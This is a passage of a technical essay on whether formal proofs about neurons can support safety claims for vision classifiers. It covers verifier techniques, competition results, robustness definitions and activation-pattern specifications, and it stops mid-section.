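# Can proofs about individual neurons support safety claims about vision systems?

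## From a firing neuron to a claim about objects

In neural network verification, computer scientists prove or refute mathematical statements about trained neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does well on examples. Networks that process images now help steer cars and read medical scans, and the engineers who build them would like the kind of guarantee they already get for conventional safety-critical software.

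Part of the difficulty is that the statements a computer can prove about a network concern numbers, such as pixel values, weights and the outputs of single neurons, while safety requirements concern trucks, pedestrians and stop signs. In *Finding Input Characterizations for Output Properties in ReLU Neural Networks*, Dingliwal, Pareek and Arora (2020) called relating the two a significant challenge. They proposed proving facts that lie close to the structure of the network, then reasoning from those facts to the safety property. They tried this mainly on a network that predicts diabetes from nine measurements, such as glucose level and blood pressure. Images are harder because a single pixel, unlike each of these measurements, means nothing by itself.

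### Neurons, layers and scores

An image reaches a network as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour in each pixel. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, then adds up the results and its own constant, the bias. This sum is the neuron's weighted input. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) neuron outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The neuron *fires* for an image if its output is above zero; if not, it is *silent*.

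Neurons are arranged in layers, and each neuron takes the outputs of the previous layer as its inputs. A layer of ReLU neurons therefore computes ReLU(Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W is the table of weights and b is the list of biases. The last layer of a classifier has one output per label, called the label's *score*, and the classifier returns the label with the highest score. We write f(x) for the label it returns for image x.

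Anyone with the weights can follow this arithmetic, but they may still not understand what function the network computes. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) compares two sets of weights for a network in which three ReLU neurons feed one output. With weights of 1, −1 and 0, the network returns exactly the larger of its two inputs, and one line of algebra shows why. With weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, it returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9, and it is much less clear what function this is. Training tends to produce a great many weights like those in the second set.

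### What a proof adds to a test

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, use an example network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and four neurons. Call them A, B, C and D:

- A = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- C = ReLU(0.5A − 0.2B)
- D = ReLU(−0.5A + 0.1B)

The score for label 1 is C − D, and the score for label 2 is D − C.

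The conjecture that C fires whenever A fires is false, even though it passes three tests. For the inputs (1, −1), (2, 0) and (3, 1), A outputs 2 each time and the weighted input of C is 1, 0.6 and 0.2, so both neurons fire. But for the input (2, 1), A outputs 1, B outputs 3, and the weighted input of C is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so A fires and C does not.

A more careful statement is true: whenever A fires and B is silent, C fires and D is silent. If B outputs zero, the weighted input of C is 0.5A, which is positive, and the weighted input of D is −0.5A, which is negative. This proves the statement for infinitely many inputs, including those nobody will ever test.

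Programs called *verifiers* automate this kind of reasoning for larger networks. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a *specification* as a condition on the input paired with a condition on the output. The specification is true if the output condition holds for every input that meets the input condition. A verifier either proves the specification, finds a counterexample such as (2, 1), or stops without an answer. It is *sound* if it never reports a false specification as proved. By contrast, a test checks one input and not the whole set of admissible inputs, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) points out.

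### Five kinds of claim about trucks and cars

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, two of which are "truck" and "automobile". Take a classifier f that someone has trained on it, and suppose that the one thing it must never do is label a truck as a car. In symbols:

for every x in Trucks, f(x) ≠ car

where Trucks is the set of all images that show a truck. The test set holds 1,000 photographs of trucks, according to Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, and each number can take 256 values, so the number of possible images has 7,399 digits. A classifier that passes all 1,000 tests has shown its behaviour on 1,000 of them.

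Researchers can try to prove several kinds of claim about such a classifier, and some are much closer to the requirement than others. Suppose they have looked at which photographs make certain neurons fire and nicknamed four of those neurons "wheels", "cargo box", "truck" and "hatchback".

A *connection fact* is a statement about linked neurons, such as "whenever 'wheels' and 'cargo box' both fire, 'truck' fires." The result about A, B, C and D is of this kind. A verifier can prove it for every possible array of pixel values, but the proof doesn't depend on the neurons' nicknames. The fact doesn't establish what makes these neurons fire or which label the classifier gives.

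A *layer rule* restricts the label for every input whose neurons at one layer meet given conditions. For example, whenever "truck" fires and "hatchback" is silent, the label is not "car". In the small network, every input for which C fires and D is silent gets label 1, because the scores are then C and −C. Together with the connection fact, this rule implies that every input for which A fires and B is silent also gets label 1. An *activation pattern* specifies which of the chosen neurons must fire and which must be silent, and an image *follows* the pattern if its neurons match. A proof of a layer rule can be valid even if no photograph of a truck follows the pattern, so the proof does not establish that trucks follow it. A truck in fog may leave the "truck" neuron silent, and then the rule does not cover that image.

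A *pixel-region claim* starts from a photograph instead: every image whose pixel values all lie within 2 steps of this photograph of a truck gets the label "truck". The usual case is *local robustness*, which Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, write as

if d(x\*, x) ≤ ε, then f(x) = f(x\*)

where x\* is the reference image, d a measure of distance and ε the permitted change. Here a real truck has entered the statement, because a person looked at the reference photograph and recognised one. The price is a very narrow reach. Shift the same truck two pixels to the left and the values along its edges can change by far more than 2 steps, which puts the new image outside the region. Benchmarks for object detectors have the same shape. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the benchmark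 built on a reduced version of the detector YOLO asks whether at least one predicted box still carries the same object after bounded changes to a given image.

The *object claim* is the requirement that f never labels a truck as a car, including trucks seen at night, from behind, or half hidden by a bus. It is still weaker than it looks, because a classifier that labels every truck a frog satisfies it, and so does one that never outputs "car". A usable specification also needs a claim about cars. The object claim also does not specify what the rest of the machine does with the label.

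That last matter belongs to the *system claim* that the vehicle keeps a minimum distance from any truck ahead. This can be the easier claim to write down, because a minimum distance is a number that sensors can measure, whereas nobody knows what the specification of an object recogniser should be. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) recommend specifying the whole system for this reason in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*. But a proof of the system claim must still account for the camera. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) describes one common device, the perception contract, in which engineers assume that the vision component's error stays below some bound and prove the system safe on that assumption. Somebody must then justify the bound, which is again a claim about images.

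A claim about objects also doesn't establish that the whole system is safe. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) splits "do not run over pedestrians" into two requirements, that the car detects all pedestrians and that it avoids all those it detects. In December 2023 a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle, and minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) attributes the fault to software that could wrongly predict the motion of a towed vehicle. A guarantee that the software never mistakes a truck for a car would not have been enough to prevent either collision.

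Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, say that a complete argument would need three proofs. The first shows that the network has some numerical property. The second shows that this property amounts to a property of the task once the inputs and outputs are given their real-world meaning. The third extends the result to the surrounding program. They also warn that a proof over real numbers can fail for the deployed code, which uses rounded arithmetic. They call the problem in the second step the embedding gap. For trucks, that step lacks two things.

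### The set Trucks has no definition in pixels

Verifiers can work on connection facts, layer rules and pixel-region claims, at least for networks of modest size. They cannot accept the object claim as input, because a specification needs a mathematical condition on x, and "x is in Trucks" is not one. The CIFAR-10 page defines its classes in words that a reader familiar with vehicles can apply but a verifier cannot. "Automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, "truck" covers "only big trucks", and pickups belong to neither.

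Engineers can write a formal safety requirement for a neural network if its inputs have known meanings. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a network for avoiding aircraft collisions whose five inputs are quantities such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft. The engineers could use intervals on these inputs to require that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. For images, Girard-Satabin and colleagues observe that every array of pixel values is technically a picture, but few of the arrays make sense and nobody can describe which ones do.

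Xie and colleagues argue that if someone could write the definition, machine learning would be unnecessary. Suppose a formula T(x) over pixel values is true exactly when x shows a truck. A programmer could then evaluate T on each incoming image, without the network, and answer "truck" whenever it is true. Their own example is the stop sign, for which the formula would have to capture every possible position, shape, angle and colour. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, likewise hold that specifying correct behaviour on the input space by hand is no easier than programming a solution directly, and Bollig makes the same point about dogs and cats.

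The argument is good, though it proves a little less than it may seem to, because the proof doesn't need an exact definition of a truck. Any set S that contains all trucks would do, but this extra freedom helps only a little. The classifier must never answer "car" on S, and a useful classifier answers "car" for nearly every photograph of a car, so S must exclude nearly every car. Defining a set that contains every truck and almost no cars would already solve the original problem.

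A more promising answer is to define images by how they arise, so that x is in Trucks if some arrangement of truck, road, light and camera would produce it. Checking a given image against this definition would mean searching through all the arrangements, so the definition does not provide a detector, and the argument of Xie and colleagues does not apply. Girard-Satabin and colleagues use this approach with a simulator, whose settings record where each pedestrian stands. Their proofs cover the images the simulator can produce, but it remains uncertain whether its pedestrians resemble those on the street.

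### A network's internal state is not ground truth

Replacing "x shows a truck" with "x makes the 'truck' neuron fire" or "x follows the truck pattern" gives a verifier a specification it can check, but it also replaces the *ground truth*, which is what the image contains, with the network's response to the image. In the extreme case, Trucks could be defined as all images for which f does not answer "car". The object claim would then be true of every classifier, however inaccurate. A definition based on neurons deeper inside the network is less obviously circular, but some of the circularity remains unless there is separate evidence that those neurons track trucks.

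The verifier in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) proves that the network gives every input exhibiting a verified pattern the label of the corresponding class. This would hold even if the label were wrong, so it does not establish the paper's claim that any such input "provably belongs to the corresponding class". Geng and colleagues show a handwritten digit that follows their verified pattern for "1" but has a ground-truth label of 7. They present it as a sign that data can be imperfect, and the human label may indeed be the doubtful one, but nothing inside the network could settle that.

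### Four views

Researchers disagree about what to do next. Geng and colleagues think activation patterns can define an object class well enough to serve as its specification. Others focus on the *circuit*, a subset of neurons and connections said to carry out one behaviour, because a proof could then rest on a mechanism that people understand. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works towards this by finding circuits with provable guarantees. Xie and colleagues think claims about objects need a second network, trained separately to recognise the object, so that the specification becomes "if the second network detects a truck, f does not answer 'car'". Still others think tests and statistical estimates should replace proof. Gopinath and colleagues already allowed for this when they suggested probabilistic guarantees for networks too large to verify.

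Much of the disagreement is about whether a neuron's firing means what its name suggests. This is doubtful enough that *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) builds images around a proposed concept to see whether the neuron responds. People also disagree about whether anyone can describe the images a system will meet. Cordeiro and colleagues note that in most cases these images have no precise mathematical definition. A third disagreement is about whether a guarantee for every input it covers is worth having if those inputs are not the ones that matter.

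## How facts about connected neurons are proved

Basing a safety claim on neurons requires a way to prove facts about them. Such proofs are hard to get, so some researchers prefer tests and estimates. Most verifiers combine two techniques. *Bound propagation* works out how high and low each neuron's output can go, one layer at a time. *Case splitting* divides the problem according to whether a chosen neuron fires, then handles each case separately.

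### Passing bounds from layer to layer

Consider a neuron B that receives the output a of a neuron A and the output c of a neuron C. (These are new neurons, not the ones in the earlier example.) The weighted input of B is

a − 1.2c − 0.1

and B fires when this is positive. The weight on a is positive, so it is tempting to conjecture that B fires whenever a is at least 1.

To check this, a verifier computes the lowest value the weighted input can take. It uses the smallest possible value of each input with a positive weight and the largest possible value of each input with a negative weight. If c can be anywhere between 0 and 1, the lowest value is 1 − 1.2 − 0.1 = −0.3, and the conjecture remains unproved. If c never exceeds 0.5, the lowest value is 1 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.3, so B must fire.

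The conjecture mentions only A and B, but whether it is true depends on C. In a realistic network it depends on many more neurons. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that uses networks with seven layers of 250 neurons. Suppose that a neuron in such a layer receives A's output with a weight of 1, and that its other 249 inputs each have a weight of −0.01 and a value between 0 and 1. Together, the other inputs can subtract 2.49, more than enough to cancel an output of 1 from A. They may never all reach their maximum at once, but a proof has to rule that out. Critics of proof illustrate this difficulty with neurons that detect curves.

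A verifier computes the ranges from the input. It starts with the range of each pixel value, computes the range of every neuron in the first layer, uses those to compute the ranges in the second layer, and so on up to the scores.

This procedure discards information about how neurons vary together. Suppose A and C both receive the same input x, which lies between 0 and 2, with a = ReLU(x) and c = ReLU(1 − x). Then a equals x, so c = ReLU(1 − a), and c is 0 whenever a is at least 1. The weighted input of B is then at least 0.9, and the conjecture is true. But a verifier that stores only a range for each neuron has a between 0 and 2 and c between 0 and 1. Adding the condition that a is at least 1 narrows the range of a but not the range of c. The verifier gets −0.3 again, which would require a = 1 and c = 1 together, and no x produces both.

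*Linear bound propagation* keeps some of the lost information by bounding each neuron with a formula instead of a number. The weighted input of C, which is 1 − x, runs from −1 to 1. Over that range the ReLU function never rises above the straight line that joins its two endpoints, and this gives c ≤ 1 − a/2. Substituting this into the weighted input of B gives

a − 1.2c − 0.1 ≥ a − 1.2(1 − a/2) − 0.1 = 1.6a − 1.3

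which is at least 0.3 when a is at least 1. This is enough to prove the conjecture, although the true minimum is 0.9. The difference of 0.6 is slack, and it did no harm here only because the conjecture was true by a comfortable margin.

When a verifier stores only the range of each neuron's output, its error grows in deeper networks. Suppose two neurons have outputs p and q, each between 1 and 2, and the next layer computes p + q and p − q + 2. A neuron in the following layer adds these results to get 2p + 2, which lies between 4 and 6. The verifier has only the separate ranges, 2 to 4 for p + q and 1 to 3 for p − q + 2, so it computes a range of 3 to 7 for their sum, twice as wide as the true range. If the pattern repeats, this ratio doubles every two layers, and after twenty layers the computed range is 1,024 times as wide as the true one.

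Linear bounds are exact in that example because every neuron always fires and passes on its weighted input unchanged. They lose accuracy at *undecided* neurons, whose weighted input could be positive or negative according to the verifier's bounds. For a weighted input between −1 and 1, the straight line overshoots the ReLU function by up to 0.5, and later layers multiply these errors by their weights and add them together.

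The number of undecided neurons depends heavily on how much the input may vary. If x lies between 1.2 and 1.4 instead of between 0 and 2, C is silent for every x, and even plain ranges give the exact minimum. This is one reason verifiers do much better on small regions around a photograph than on all possible arrays of pixels.

### Splitting on whether a neuron fires

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can pick an undecided neuron and consider separately the cases where it fires and where it is silent. In the example, if C is silent, then c = 0 and the weighted input of B is a − 0.1, which is at least 0.9. If C fires, then x is below 1, so a is also below 1, which contradicts the assumption. Together, the two cases prove the conjecture with no slack in the bounds.

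Checking every case always works in principle, because once the verifier has fixed whether each neuron fires, every output is a linear function of the input, and standard methods can find its exact minimum. But k undecided neurons can produce up to 2^k cases. Cordeiro and colleagues use the example of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, which have 300 neurons each and so could produce up to 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits. A verifier therefore has to dismiss most cases in bulk, either because they are contradictory or because the bounds already settle them. Researchers who work on compact proofs hope to shorten the work further by using an understanding of how the network computes its answer.

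The verifier Marabou searches for a counterexample to the specification. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, explain that it treats the input and output of every neuron as variables. The weighted sums become linear equations, and each ReLU becomes a further constraint between two variables. A counterexample is a set of values that satisfies all the constraints but violates the specification.

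For neuron B, Marabou would look for values with a ≥ 1 and a weighted input of zero or less. If it first ignores the ReLU of C, it can choose x = 1, a = 1 and c = 1, which give B a weighted input of −0.3. But the weighted input of C is then 1 − 1 = 0, so c should be 0. Changing c to 0 raises the weighted input of B to 0.9, which rules out this counterexample. Changing x to 0 would justify c = 1, but it would also make a equal to 0, violating a ≥ 1. Marabou repairs such violations one at a time with a variant of the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints, and tightens the range of each variable as it goes. Where necessary, it considers the cases where a neuron fires and where it doesn't separately. If every case is impossible, there is no counterexample and the specification is true.

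α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, uses bound propagation as its main tool and splits only when it has to. According to Ladner and colleagues, it first computes linear bounds for the whole network on a graphics processor. If these leave the question open, it splits on an undecided neuron, computes new bounds for each case, discards the cases that the bounds settle, and splits the rest again. This procedure is called branch and bound.

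The Greek letters refer to two ways of making the bounds tighter. If z is the weighted input of an undecided neuron, then the line αz is never above ReLU(z) for any α between 0 and 1. Each such α gives a valid lower bound, but some give much tighter bounds on the final output, and the program adjusts thousands of α values at once to find good ones.

The β handles the splits. In the case where C is silent, 1 − x ≤ 0 and the weighted input of B is x − 0.1. If the verifier ignores the condition on x and lets x range from 0 to 2, the lowest value is −0.1. To account for the condition, it adds β(1 − x), where β can be any number that is zero or more. Since 1 − x is never positive in this case, the addition cannot raise the value, so any lower bound on the new expression is also valid for the old one. With β = 1 the expression becomes x − 0.1 + 1 − x = 0.9, which is the exact minimum for this case,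 found without restricting the range of x.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen entered a deliberately simple program, SuperSimple, in the same competition, and its results show how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds with adjustable α, but never splits. On the aircraft networks it proved 54 specifications, while α,β-CROWN proved 139. On a set of harder claims about image classifiers with 100 labels, SuperSimple proved none and α,β-CROWN proved 127. Bounds alone are therefore usually not enough for image networks of any real difficulty.

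### Local robustness

The same techniques apply to labels, because a label's score is computed in the same way as a neuron's weighted input. To prove that every image in a region gets the label "truck", a verifier shows that the score for "truck" minus the score for each other label stays above zero throughout the region. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, so this takes nine comparisons.

The standard claim of this kind is local robustness, which covers every image in the region within a distance ε of a reference photograph. Researchers often write ε as a fraction of the full range of pixel values, so 2/255 means each pixel value may change by up to 2 steps. During the proof, a verifier also proves many facts about single neurons, such as "this neuron fires for every image in the region". These facts may be false outside the region.

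Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, made an early attempt to verify image classifiers in this way. They had no formal specification of correct classification, so they checked only whether the label stays the same throughout a region around the image. Their program searched the region in small steps, layer by layer. If the step sizes met certain conditions, the program was guaranteed to find any misclassified image in the region. On CIFAR-10, it found slightly altered photographs of cars that a network labelled as a bird, a frog, an airplane and a horse.

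To connect their method to what people see, Huang and colleagues assume that a person would give every point in the region the same label. This is reasonable for small changes to pixels, because anyone can look at the resulting pictures. It is much harder to justify for regions deeper in the network, which their method also uses, because a point there is a list of neuron outputs, and a person has no natural way to judge whether it still looks like a car.

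A proof of local robustness can hold even when the network labels the image incorrectly, so researchers report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and on which a verifier has proved it locally robust.

Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks that Kaulen trained to be easy to certify. The better of the two CIFAR-10 networks for ε = 2/255 labels 85.37% of test images correctly, but its certified accuracy is 60.28%. For ε = 8/255, the best accuracy falls to 57.74% and the best certified accuracy to 35.49%. On these small photographs with ten labels, a guarantee against changes of 8 steps per pixel value currently requires giving up a lot of ordinary accuracy.

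Some of the shortfall in certified accuracy is due to the verifier. At 2/255, a narrower network has an accuracy of 83.54%, which is lower than that of the network above, but its certified accuracy is higher, at 66.04%. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 658 of the 10,000 images for the narrower network and on 1,433 for the wider one. If all of those images were robust, certified accuracy would be 72.62% for the narrower network and 74.61% for the wider one, so it isn't clear which is more robust. Over all six networks, the verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images, and those images alone took almost 35 days of computing.

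The regions are small in physical terms too. In the MetaRoom benchmark, a camera moves slightly in a scanned indoor scene, and the network has to keep giving the same label. The movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree. A moving vehicle covers that distance in well under a thousandth of a second. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, α,β-CROWN proved 94 of these 100 claims and refuted 5, which is a good result for the verifier.

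### A claim about every pair of inputs

Local robustness concerns one reference image at a time, so a thousand proofs establish nothing about the next photograph. The obvious remedy is to demand the same of every pair of images:

for all x and x′, if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then f(x) = f(x′)

Unfortunately, no useful classifier satisfies this. Any image that the classifier labels "truck" can be turned into any image that it labels "car" by changing one pixel value by one step at a time. The label must change somewhere along the way, and the images just before and after that change differ by only one step. The claim is therefore false for every classifier that uses more than one label, as soon as ε allows a change of one step.

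Athavale and colleagues avoid this by requiring stability only where the network is confident. A function called softmax turns the scores s₁, …, sₙ into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the confidence of the network is the largest of them:

conf(x) = the largest of e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ))

Their definition, written for images, is

for all x and x′, if d(x, x′) ≤ ε and conf(x) > κ, then f(x) = f(x′)

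where κ is a chosen threshold. A classifier may now change its label between a truck and a car, provided that its confidence drops to κ or below before it comes within ε of the change.

To prove a claim about pairs of inputs, the verifier copies the network and treats both copies as one larger network with two inputs. It then searches for two nearby inputs for which the first copy is confident and the second gives a different label. Marabou cannot handle softmax directly, so Athavale and colleagues replace it with an approximation of 35 straight segments, and their proof accounts for the approximation error.

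That allowance depends on the number of labels n. The largest possible error is

(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2δ

where δ is the error from the straight segments, 0.005 in their experiments. For two labels the formula gives 0.01, which hardly matters. For the ten labels of CIFAR-10 it gives 0.51, more than half of the whole confidence scale. Extending the method to image classifiers would therefore require a better approximation as well as faster verifiers.

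Their own experiments use tables of personal data and networks with at most 50 neurons. For a network that predicts credit risk, they found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75. They also tested fairness, which they define like robustness except that the two inputs must differ in a sensitive attribute. A network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about the risk that defendants will reoffend, could give different predictions for two closely matched people of different ethnicities, even when its confidence in one of the predictions was above 0.99. At a threshold of 0.999, the verifier proved that this could not happen, but the proof took 171 minutes.

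A proof at such a high threshold may not cover many people. At the extreme, a network whose confidence never exceeds κ satisfies the definition automatically. Like local robustness, the definition can hold for a network whose labels are wrong. For images, "all x" includes random static, so a counterexample might be two images that no camera would record. This kind of global claim covers far more inputs than local robustness does, but it is still about pixel values rather than physical objects such as trucks.

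### Why verification is hard in the worst case

Searching for a counterexample in a ReLU network is *NP-complete*. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, even if finding one may take very long. Here the solution can be a list of which neurons fire. Once that list is fixed, all the remaining conditions are linear, and a computer can check them in time that grows only as a power of the network's size.

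An NP-complete problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. One can show this for networks by translating a known NP-complete problem into a question about a network. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester did this for a competition benchmark, using 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to "true" or "false" so that every clause in a list is true. An example of a clause is "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃".

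The translation uses one network input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause above, the neuron ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Subtracting the outputs of all such neurons from 1 gives a score that reaches 1 only if every clause is true. A second score rules out inputs such as 0.5. It adds up ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for all the variables, and this expression is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes the first score at least 1 and the second score zero. For v variables and c clauses, this takes c + 2v neurons in a single layer, the same number as in Manino's benchmark.

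A verifier that handled every network in a time that grew only as a power of the network's size would therefore solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP equally fast. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, but nobody has proved it impossible. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT takes a time exponential in the number of variables, which by the translation above would mean that verification takes a time exponential in the number of inputs in the worst case. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, so it no longer supports this sharper limit. The refutation does not immediately provide a fast verifier, because a formula that describes a network may have many more variables than the network has neurons, which could cancel the gain.

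Worst-case results are a poor guide to the networks that people train. In 2025, three of the verifiers solved all 100 of Manino's problems, which had up to 100 variables. But a trained network can be far too hard to verify even if it contains no logic puzzle, because too many of its neurons are undecided.

### What verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026

The annual competition gives each verifier the same networks, specifications and time limits, on hardware of equal cost. In the 2026 main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems: it proved that the specification held in 1,982 and found a counterexample in 1,182. The table below lists its results on the aircraft networks and on four kinds of image classifier.

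| Networks | Parameters | Year | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 2026 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 labels | 2.5–3.8 million | 2026 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet, 200 labels | 3.6 million | 2025 | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGG16, full-size photographs | 138 million | 2025 | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 2025 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |

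Verifiers now solve more problems in less time. When researchers first verified the aircraft networks, a problem could take anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN solved 129 of 200 problems in 2025 and 160 in 2026.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is about 1,800 times as large as the larger vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN settled every problem about it. Those problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 pixel values, and changing only a few pixels leaves most neurons decided. Difficulty also depends on how a network computes its function. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University wrote a program, ReluSplitter, that makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it to compute exactly the same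 function with more undecided neurons. For example, if z always lies between 0 and 2, the program could replace it with 1 + ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(1 − z), which equals z but introduces two undecided neurons.

The vision transformers are especially instructive because transformers are a standard design for modern vision systems. The networks discussed so far multiply image-dependent quantities only by fixed weights, but a transformer also multiplies such quantities by one another, so verifying it requires additional kinds of bounds. The two transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and label about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. With ε = 1/255 and 100 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN left 75 of 200 problems unresolved. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, deliberately made it hard by leaving out images that a simpler method could already certify and images for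 which the team had found a counterexample, so the result does not estimate how often verification succeeds on a typical image. But the networks are tiny, and it would be optimistic to expect the same methods to work soon on a transformer of the size that a car might use.

The competition has also included simplified object detectors. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 61 of 72 claims about a reduced version of YOLO. Another verifier, NNV, reported 71, but one of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, so these may not all be proofs. On CIFAR-100 that year, NNV reported 190 of 200 claims as proved, but the organisers counted 19 of those verdicts as wrong when they allowed for small rounding errors.

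These mistakes matter because a proof is useful only if the verifier is sound. The organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance, so they discover a false proof only if another verifier produces a counterexample. To test for false proofs, the α,β-CROWN team built a set of problems with hidden counterexamples. In 2025 all 50 problems in the set had one, but the verifier NeuralSAT reported 12 of them as proved and the verifier CORA reported 18. Rounding seems to be part of the explanation. When the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth, their count of wrong answers rose by exactly 12 for NeuralSAT and 18 for CORA. A counterexample that works on one computer can fail on another because the two round differently, so the 2026 rules specify one reference program to decide whether a counterexample is valid.

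AI is now also used to write verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created one called Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It came second in the 2026 competition, with 2,278.6 points to 2,344 for α,β-CROWN, and the organisers did not list it among the verifiers that gave incorrect results. AI could plausibly speed up work on verification considerably, but its use also makes independent checking more important, because people may not have read all of the code that produced a verdict.

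The best protection would be for each verifier to output its proof in a form that a small, separate program can check. Research on such proofs is growing, and Ladner and colleagues name them as a longer-term goal for the competition, but the rules do not yet require them. For now, a verifier that reports a counterexample must supply an input that anyone can run, but people have to trust the verifier's code when it reports that a property is "proved".

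## First view: activation patterns can define an object class

A verifier cannot work with a truck's appearance, so it needs a mathematical condition to stand in for "x shows a truck". Geng and colleagues propose taking that condition from the trained network. If the network labels trucks well, it must already group them somehow, and a verifier can work with the firing of its neurons. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes this as using a separate learning algorithm to find the specification.

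### Far apart in pixels, alike inside the network

Most of the evidence comes from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 10,000 of them in the test set. Researchers usually measure the distance between two images by the largest difference in any one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. By this measure, two images of the digit 1 by different writers can be about as far apart as any two images, because moving a pen stroke sideways by its own width turns some pixels from black to white.

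Geng and colleagues pick a test image of a 1 whose nearest training image is 0.53 away. Changing that training image by only 0.2 can make the network answer 8. A proof of local robustness around the training image can therefore only cover changes smaller than 0.2, which excludes the test image. A faster verifier would not help, because the network is not robust over the larger region. This example is typical. In every class, even the two closest images were more than 0.05 apart, the largest change in the MNIST problems of the 2021 verification competition, and local robustness around the training images covered none of the test images.

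Inside the network, images of the same digit look much more alike. Many neurons fire for nearly every 1, and many others stay silent. An activation pattern that lists these neurons describes a region of inputs whose shape depends on how the network groups images, not on distance to one picture.

Gopinath and colleagues worked out the shape of such regions in 2019. If a pattern fixes every neuron up to some layer, the inputs that follow it form a single convex region with flat sides. If it leaves some neurons free, the region is a union of many such pieces and can bend around other classes. In the small network from the first section, A fires and B is silent exactly when x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. The inputs that meet both conditions form an endless wedge. A square centred on the input (0, −1) leaves the wedge as soon as it extends 0.5 in each direction.

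### Mining a pattern from examples

To find a pattern for the digit 1, Geng and colleagues run all the training images of 1 through the network and compute, for each neuron, the share of images for which it fires. They choose a number δ between 0.5 and 1, the *relaxing factor*, and apply three rules:

- if the share is at least δ, the pattern requires the neuron to fire;
- if the share is at most 1 − δ, the pattern requires it to be silent;
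- otherwise the pattern leaves the neuron free.

Suppose there are 6,000 training images and δ is 0.99. A neuron that fired for 5,950 of them must fire, one that fired for 50 must be silent, and one that fired for 3,000 can do either.

At δ = 1, the pattern includes only neurons that behave identically for every training image, so it is short and nearly every image of the digit follows it. Lowering δ adds neurons to the pattern. Each one adds a condition, so fewer images follow the pattern.

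The formal definition with δ = 0.99 requires 99% of the images to follow the whole pattern, but the algorithm, which Geng and colleagues call approximate, applies the threshold to each neuron separately, so fewer images may follow it. With 100 images and 100 neurons, each neuron could deviate on a different image, and then every neuron would pass the threshold but no image would follow the whole pattern. In practice, the exceptions are concentrated in the same few images. On an MNIST network with four layers of 256 neurons, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* reports a pattern of 751 neurons for the digit 0, which 79.5% of the training images follow. If each neuron had deviated on 1% of the images independently of the others, only about one image in 1,900 would have followed the pattern. The neurons therefore behave as a group, which is the best evidence for the premise of this view.

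### Two properties to prove

Write Pᵢ for the pattern of digit i and sᵢ(x) for the score of label i. *Pattern robustness* means that the network gives label i to everything that follows the pattern:

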